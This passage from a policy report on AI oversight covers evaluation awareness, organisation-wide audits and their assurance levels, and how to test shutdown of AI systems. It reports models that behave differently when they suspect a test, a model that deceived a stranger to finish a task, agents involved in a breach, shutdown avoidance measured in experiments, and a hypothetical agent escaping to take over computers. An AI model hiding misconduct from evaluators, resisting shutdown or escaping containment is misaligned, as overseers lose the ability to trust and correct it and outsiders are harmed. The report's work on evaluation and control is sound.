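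None of this is a good reason to test less. If nobody had tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, an organisation using it for real work might have been the first to see that it would deceive a stranger to finish a task. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs support a similar conclusion, because they would apply these precautions before release testing begins.

### When a model suspects a test

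Containment protects outsiders during a test but does not make the result reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Alignment evaluations give a model the opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

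The model may consider the possibility without being sure of it, and the figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. It does make good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 such tests and sees no misconduct. If suspicion does not affect the model's behaviour and the runs are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. But if any suspicion is enough to make the model behave, only the 40 tests without suspicion provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. The evaluator would then need 25,000 tests to get back to 0.3%, even assuming that the model always mentions its suspicions in writing.

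The truth probably lies between these extremes, and evaluators need to know where. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 offers a partial answer. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the model's behavioural audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The 43% therefore measures a stronger form of awareness than UK AISI's 96%, on a different set of tests. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the results for awareness.

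Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed UK AISI's July test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. In the original test, those people were real. A model that mistakes ordinary use for a test could do harm while following what it believes are the rules of an exercise.

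The model's stated belief may not have explained its conduct. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would harm real people. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The results cannot show whether Anthropic made these models better behaved or whether they became better at spotting this kind of test.

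Evaluators should therefore give more weight to bad results than to good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

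The same applies to tests of ability, though the 96% figure does not measure awareness in those. A model that completes a cyber range by the intended route has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspects a test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be holding back. A regulator who receives a reassuring result could ask the developer to repeat part of the test with stronger and weaker signs of testing, and to report how much the behaviour changed. If the difference is large, or the developer has not measured it, the developer has to justify release mainly by controls that would still work if the model misbehaved.

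## Third-party audits

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. No test of a model's abilities could have shown that they would do this. An outsider has to examine the company as well as the model to find that kind of weakness. People use "audit" loosely for at least three different jobs, which support different conclusions.

In a model test, evaluators examine a particular model and report what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. CAISI and UK AISI mostly do this kind of work. In a compliance check, an auditor compares a company's conduct with its own framework, as the FRONTIER Act's annual auditor would. An organisation-wide audit covers all of a company's models, including those it never releases, as well as its computing hardware, its security and how its staff make decisions.

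Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend the audit of the whole organisation. Their main reason is that an auditor can be right about the thing examined and still wrong about the company, which they call an "abstraction error". It can happen in several ways:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the findings describe a product that no longer exists.
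- Engineers connect a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat to a long chain of tools, and the combination does harm that neither part would do alone.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the weights badly, so a thief can run the model without any safeguards.

An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products before July 2026 would have missed the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

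### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
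|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal information | No glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, unredacted safety cases, computing records, interviews across departments | The company's tests ran as described, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
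| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

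The lower levels resemble financial practice, where a reviewer can offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance depending on how much evidence the review produced. AAL-4 comes from arms control, where inspectors must assume the other side may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and their findings described products at a single point in time, though companies kept changing them. The paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-2, which it described as achievable by mid-2026, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

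METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, was one of the few assessments the paper credited with reaching AAL-1. METR also reviewed later Risk Reports and did not always agree with them. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

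### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most ambitious assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup matters for every other control, because if a company improves its models twice as fast, evaluators have half as long to test each advance.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

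*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Public launches don't reveal those dates, and a model may help build its successor for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

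Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their evidence included an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

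In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. A company could have quoted the 12 to impress investors or the 1.1 to reassure regulators, while an evaluator with no product to sell had less reason to do either.

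The assessment does not exactly match any of the four levels. Its length, interviews and use of computing records resemble AAL-2. But METR worked from Anthropic's records without testing the newest models, and before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also studied only one question, so the result gives no assurance about biological safeguards or the security of the model weights.

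### The disagreement over the August report

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

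The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was, which readers need to know about a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI had acted on a similar doubt when it restricted Astra in August.

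METR published this review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. The review is good evidence for giving outsiders confidential material, because someone who had read only the public report could not have raised the same objection. The 16-week gap makes it weaker evidence that outsiders can correct a company in time.

### What readers did not get to see

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

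The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to tell readers where a conclusion depended on something it could not show them, and it published a table of what it had and had not been able to discuss. This was useful because readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust, which METR thought was "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

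McCandlish's argument also has some merit on safety grounds. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the same argument would justify redacting almost any embarrassing detail about research, and the company decides when it applies.

A lighter review published two weeks earlier went differently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The formal right to publish therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the public will learn. Evaluators with deeper access see more information that the company wants to keep secret, so outsiders may be least able to check the evidence behind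 the most thorough audits.

Giving an official the full version could reduce this problem. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to send the AI Office their own reports largely unredacted. Brundage and colleagues would go further at AAL-3 by having an oversight body read the unredacted audit and inspect the auditor's work. A second team of evaluators with the same access as METR could also check its judgement without publishing trade secrets.

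### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making such access permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down and asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

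Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for the others. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Companies that signed a recent White House accord, including Anthropic, had also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Both Anthropic's own commitment and the pledges in the accord are voluntary.

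Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic would not be able to silence them because it cannot veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions, and the November assessment showed that these can be extensive.

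Evaluators who work on site, instead of visiting before a release, can watch staff discuss an alert and see whether they follow their own rules. They can also learn about a model while it is still only in internal use. The risk is that evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will come to see things as those people do.

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, considers the two fundamentally different. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which cites a CNBC report. The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. Hill said that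 if the company also chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their findings, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, who leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models for several developers, confirmed that evaluators have no veto. He said they can force a company to make an informed decision, because it cannot claim ignorance after a written warning. This power is modest but could matter a good deal in a later lawsuit.

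If a private evaluator had a veto, a non-profit with a few dozen staff would decide whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could sell its product, and it would face enormous pressure from both sides. It makes more sense to require the evaluator to report a serious danger to an official with the power to act, as the FRONTIER Act would. Stronger powers have also had limits in bank supervision. Hill acknowledged that examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

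### Who chooses, who pays and who is qualified

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the assessment, one team member was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

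Gyges thinks METR's ties are too close for disclosure to be enough. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

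METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. It rejected the reasoning in one of the company's Risk Reports, questioned a threshold in the next and publicly criticised the redactions, even though it needed the company's cooperation. But none of these criticisms kept Anthropic from releasing a model. Nobody knows how the relationship would hold up if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model worth billions of dollars.

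Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and, at AAL-3 and above, payment from a source other than the company. They also want a body to audit the auditors, able to withdraw their accreditation and modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

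Strict rules would shrink a pool of experts that is already small. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also worked with UK AISI and given technical help to the EU's AI Office, so the same non-profit advises regulators and assesses the companies they regulate. People who design oversight are in demand too. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to California's SB 53 in November (Ziosi 2026, in *Trust but Verify*), one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A waiting period might keep some of these people independent, but it might also discourage them from becoming auditors.

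Auditors need expertise as much as independence. Ziegler pointed out that testing a model from the outside can show whether it can do something dangerous, but that judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, permissions, security controls and logs. Few people can interpret all of these well, and fewer also understand virology or network security. Audit organisations could combine specialists from several firms, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and make one lead auditor responsible for the result.

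### Secrets and liability

Every new evaluator with access to a model or its records is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

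Neither attack involved a developer's weights, and an audit doesn't have to move them. METR's recent work at Anthropic relied on records and interviews, and evaluators can use company equipment in company offices so that the most sensitive material stays there. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. These methods suit AAL-1 and AAL-2 well. At AAL-3, auditors need full access to every model, so weak security at the auditor could offset part of the audit's benefit.

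Auditors also need legal protection, because attacking a model's safeguards may break its terms of use or even the law. The paper recommends legal "safe harbors" for good-faith auditing, limited to auditors who follow established best practices so that nobody escapes responsibility altogether. The cyber tests of July 2026 suggest another limit. A safe harbor could reasonably stop a developer from suing its auditor for breaking a safeguard, but it should not stop an uninvolved company from suing if the auditor's agents break into its servers.

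Insurance could strengthen the incentive for rigorous audits, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to demand one first. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require companies that sell frontier AI to the state to carry explicit cover.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Audit fees are small for the largest companies, although opponents of mandatory audits often raise cost first. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "large" spends $1 billion on AI over three years, and a $1 million audit every year would add 0.3% to that. Staff time and delay may cost more than the fee. Hill warns that continuous supervision in banking can favour large firms, which absorb the cost more easily than small competitors. Dave Karpf raises a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf,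 2026). He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Legislators can address the cost by exempting small developers, as the American bills do, and Karpf's concern by writing the rules themselves instead of adopting a company's plan.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July breach, values outside evaluators but thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Good results on a behavioural test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra would rather have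 companies publish more of the evidence, so that the whole field can argue about it and work out standards.

Brundage and colleagues answer that publication cannot replace auditing, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders need experts to interpret the rest. METR's work partly supports both positions. METR could see without a settled standard that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey. But its team did not fully agree about the acceleration itself, and the redactions prevented other researchers from settling the matter.

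The most serious risk is false assurance, which could make a poor audit worse than none. Customers and officials may relax when a company announces that independent auditors have examined it, even though an AAL-1 audit cannot detect deliberate concealment and may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, list its assumptions and expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds. These details would help regulators and insurers, who read such reports closely, more than ordinary customers, who may notice only that the company passed.

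A legislature could also phase in the requirement, perhaps starting by making developers state checkable safety claims, such as how quickly staff must respond to an alert or which models employees may use before testing is complete. Auditors can verify such claims now, without waiting for a science of loss of control. An auditor who had checked how OpenAI handled alerts in June might have found the weakness before the agents did.

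## Testing whether a shutdown works

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that refineries and chemical plants already widely use emergency shutdown systems. Before anyone can shut down an AI system, someone has to notice a harmful event, connect it to a particular model and decide to act, and more work remains after the model stops. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act focus on the ability to carry out a shutdown order, but a developer could have that ability and still fail at any other step.

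Researchers and companies have described tests for some of the steps. Tests for the rest have to come by analogy from other fields.

| Step | Measurable criterion | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | Hours from the first harmful act to an alert that staff understand | Check current monitors against past incidents; plant a harmless imitation without warning staff | Past incidents: described. Planted one: analogy |
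| Tracing it to a model | Hours from an outsider's complaint to the right model and run | Send the developer a victim's logs from a staged event | Analogy |
| Deciding | Minutes from the alert to a recorded decision by someone with authority | Tabletop exercise; unannounced night-time call to staff on duty | Tabletop: described. Night call: analogy |
| Carrying out the order | Seconds from the order to the last action; share of forged orders refused | Live drill; genuine and forged requests to working agents | Drill and genuine requests: described. Forgeries: analogy |
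| Reaching every copy | Number of copies still running after an hour | Compare the developer's list of copies with data-centre and billing records | Analogy |
| Keeping dependent services safe | Share of essential work that continues | Run a hospital ward or payment desk for a shift without the model | Analogy |
| Preserving evidence | Share of staged events that investigators can reconstruct | Restore records from offline copies; audit the logs after a drill | Restoring: described. Reconstruction: analogy |
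| Deciding when to restart | Written conditions that predate the stop, and an independent check that they hold | Give reviewers a repair with a planted flaw | Analogy |

### A fast switch after a slow start

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and begins taking over outside computers, starting with one and doubling the number every 24 hours. One company has invested in a very fast shutdown switch, and another in better monitoring. All the figures are invented.

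| | Fast switch | Better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the escape | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Tracing it to the agent | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Deciding to stop | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Carrying out the order | 1 minute | 4 hours |
| Total | About 126 hours | 94 hours |
| Computers taken over | About 38 | About 15 |

If the first company had kept a four-hour switch, the agent would have reached about 43 computers, so the faster switch protected only five. Detecting the escape 36 hours sooner protected far more, even with a slow switch.

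In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to trace the main intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. The difference between a switch that takes an hour and one that takes 35 seconds is less than half of one per cent of that delay. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's letter in June, but the letter had already named the models, so Anthropic did not have to identify them first.

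A fast switch is much more useful when an alert triggers it automatically, because the system can then pause before anyone has traced the event or met to discuss it. But false alarms will also trigger the switch. If monitors watch 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they will stop ten healthy runs every day. A developer can easily accept that in its own tests, but less easily when the agent is halfway through ordering a hospital's medicines.

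### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

In his incident study, Perez also recorded what stops harmful AI systems in practice. He used the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, which held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his method and gave the other 1,400 to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers.

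The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had finalized before applying them to the full set, and decided many of the hardest cases himself.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

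- private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product: 76
- orders from government agencies: 58
- court orders: 41
- cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers: 34
- technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch: 32

The 80% does not mean that four shutdowns in five failed. Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete, and some harms, such as a fatal car crash, were over before anyone could have intervened. A shutdown that prevents harm is also less likely to appear in an incident database.

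In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but didn't, because legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among incidents involving agentic systems, legal authority was missing in five and technology in 30.

These classifications are less certain than the precise counts suggest. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

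The legal share depends even more on Perez's convention of counting deepfakes on platforms as a legal gap. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%. The convention is defensible because platforms can remove a deepfake once they know about it, but the headline finding would not hold without it.

The finding on agents rests on only 30 technical gaps, and the category includes driverless cars. Fifteen of the gaps concerned vehicles, eight concerned robots and six concerned software agents. Six is too few to establish what agents like OpenAI's usually lack. The 340 unused stops are a stronger reason to test how people decide whether to stop a system, as well as how quickly the shutdown mechanism responds, although the models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available.

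### Noticing, tracing and deciding

An alarm is useful only if the people who hear it understand it. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but staff attributed them to a familiar problem with liquid in the pipes. A release of toxic gas killed four workers. A test that only checked whether the alarms sounded would have missed this misunderstanding. Testers should therefore measure the time until someone correctly explains the alert, not just until it appears on a screen.

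The warning also has to leave enough time to act. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes ten seconds, that leaves 37 seconds, which is enough for an automatic pause but not for a phone call.

A developer could test tracing by having a friendly organisation report a staged intrusion and supply only the logs a real victim would have. Staff would then have to find the responsible run among thousands. Barnett and colleagues suggest that investigators might trace a rogue system's internet address to a data centre, but warn that tracing could become effectively impossible if many copies were running on personal computers. A staged intrusion launched from the developer's own servers therefore tests only the easier case.

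Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, are better suited to testing the decision to shut down a model. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Participants debated when the attacks would amount to a national crisis. They also faced a conflict of interest, because the state had funded the developer and would have to admit a failure to act against it. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight rival appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over the first model.

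An exercise like this takes little effort and can expose unclear authority. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds in company frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that the frameworks sometimes also leave unclear who has the authority to make decisions. A simple test is to give several employees the same ambiguous alert and ask each who can stop the model. If they name different people, the company has learned before an emergency that authority is unclear.

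Clear authority to shut a system down may still not be enough. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Anyone may press the marked stop button in an emergency, but surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without doing so. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to press the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

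Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference. Trained professionals also hesitate. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites research finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Participants in a tabletop exercise know that stopping the imaginary model has no real consequences, so they may be more willing to stop it than they would be at work. An unannounced drill would give a more realistic result, because the person on duty would believe for a few minutes that a valuable training run was at stake.

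### Stopping every copy

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents obey an order to stop by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work. The agent can check that the request is genuine before it halts or carries on. The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on standard programming tasks and on logs from real developers. Because the requests interrupt ordinary work, the results should be more relevant to daily use than those from an invented moral dilemma.

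Checking whether a request is genuine matters because agents can also be too obedient. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A drill should therefore mix forged orders with real ones and fail an agent that obeys all of them, even if it stops instantly.

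Stopping a whole service is also much harder than stopping one agent. Powerful models run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). A procedure that stops 99.5% of 2,000 copies leaves ten running, and one of those could be the copy doing the damage. In July, OpenAI found a little-used version of its research model ten days after the alert that began the model's shutdown.

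Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. A written estimate proves little until someone measures the actual time. Auditors could measure it in a drill by comparing the developer's list of copies with independent records, such as cloud bills and chip activity in each data centre. The developer would need to explain any machine still busy after the shutdown order.

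Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute for a complete list. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find the right building, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A power company could rehearse the legal and practical steps without disconnecting anyone, but this would not show how long the backup generators last.

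### Safe states and wrongful stops

The escalator is an easy case because stopping it usually makes people safer. A chemical plant may hold materials that are hot, pressurized or still reacting, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak the operators were trying to prevent. Engineers therefore design a sequence that brings the plant to a defined safe state, and trained staff follow it. US law similarly requires a court that halts dangerous work to let the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

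*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) quotes similar advice from the US standards institute NIST, that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when the risks become unacceptable. For an agent, a safe state might mean no half-finished payments, no scheduled tasks and no working passwords. Testers can check each of these directly, and should check again a day or two later because another program may restart the agent.

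The second check matters because a shutdown can remove one danger and create a larger one, as happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A freight train carrying crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above the town. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive supplied. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and explosions killed 47 people.

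Railways also limit the harm of a mistaken stop. On modern trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. This prevents a passenger from stranding a smoke-filled train in a tunnel, but it works only if passengers know the driver has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, about 13 people climbed out onto the track after pulling the alarm and seeing little or no response. Customers who report a dangerous agent also need a prompt acknowledgement, or they may take risky measures of their own.

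False and malicious alarms are common enough to plan for. One British train operator counted 219 deliberate misuses of its alarms in 2018. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because a prank could make riders fall, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone. A developer faces the same trade-off between easy access and misuse when it decides how many employees can stop a model. It can let more people pause a single run, where a mistake does little harm, and require two people to agree before shutting down a service that hospitals depend on.

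Organisations that depend on a model also need their own tests. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI tools for one planned shift, with staff ready to restore them. Barnett and colleagues add that stock markets, power grids and supply chains need circuit breakers, which contain a failure before it spreads. These help whether the AI system or its sudden absence causes the failure.

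A drill is also an unusually good test of evidence, because the organisers know exactly what happened. They can give investigators only the surviving logs and count how many staged events the investigators identify. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where an agent can't reach them, and practise restoring them.

Aviation has the clearest model for restarting. In March 2019 regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. The US ban set no end date and lasted 20 months, and each aircraft had to receive specified corrections before it could fly again. Regulators needed less evidence to ground the aircraft than to let them return. That is sensible when restarting by mistake could kill people and stopping by mistake only costs money, but someone must define the repair. Anthropic had no such standard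 to meet when it negotiated Fable 5's return in June 2026. A company could test its restart procedure by giving reviewers a plausible repair that contains a deliberate flaw and seeing whether they approve it.

### Systems that don't cooperate

Some AI models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring, in experiments and in use. People disagree about how much we can infer from this about more powerful systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the evidence can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Perez classified only two of his 1,213 incidents as cases of a system resisting, although few of the incidents involved agents.

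Because a model might resist shutdown, a failed drill is more informative than a successful one. If a company can't stop a cooperative model in a planned drill, it almost certainly can't stop an uncooperative one in an emergency. But a successful drill with a cooperative model mainly tests the staff, the records and the servers. Even 300 successful drills would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and this bound assumes that a real emergency resembles the drills. That assumption would be false if the model recognised drills and behaved well only during them.

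Results from one model are also a poor guide to how another will behave. In experiments discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an instruction to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Those models are now old, and their successors may behave better or worse. Developers would need to repeat such tests for each new model and after any major change in its training.

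The better approach is to test controls that work without the model's cooperation. Perez points out that the people who run an agent's software can revoke its passwords or close its connections whatever the model outputs. A drill can cut off an agent this way without warning it first. A harder version, borrowing from safeguard red teaming, would have experts try to keep a harmless task running while the shutdown team tried to end it. This exercise would need strict containment.

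The shutdown machinery also needs protection from people who might tamper with it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers, the equipment meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A drill that tests the switch under normal conditions would not reveal whether an intruder could disable it.

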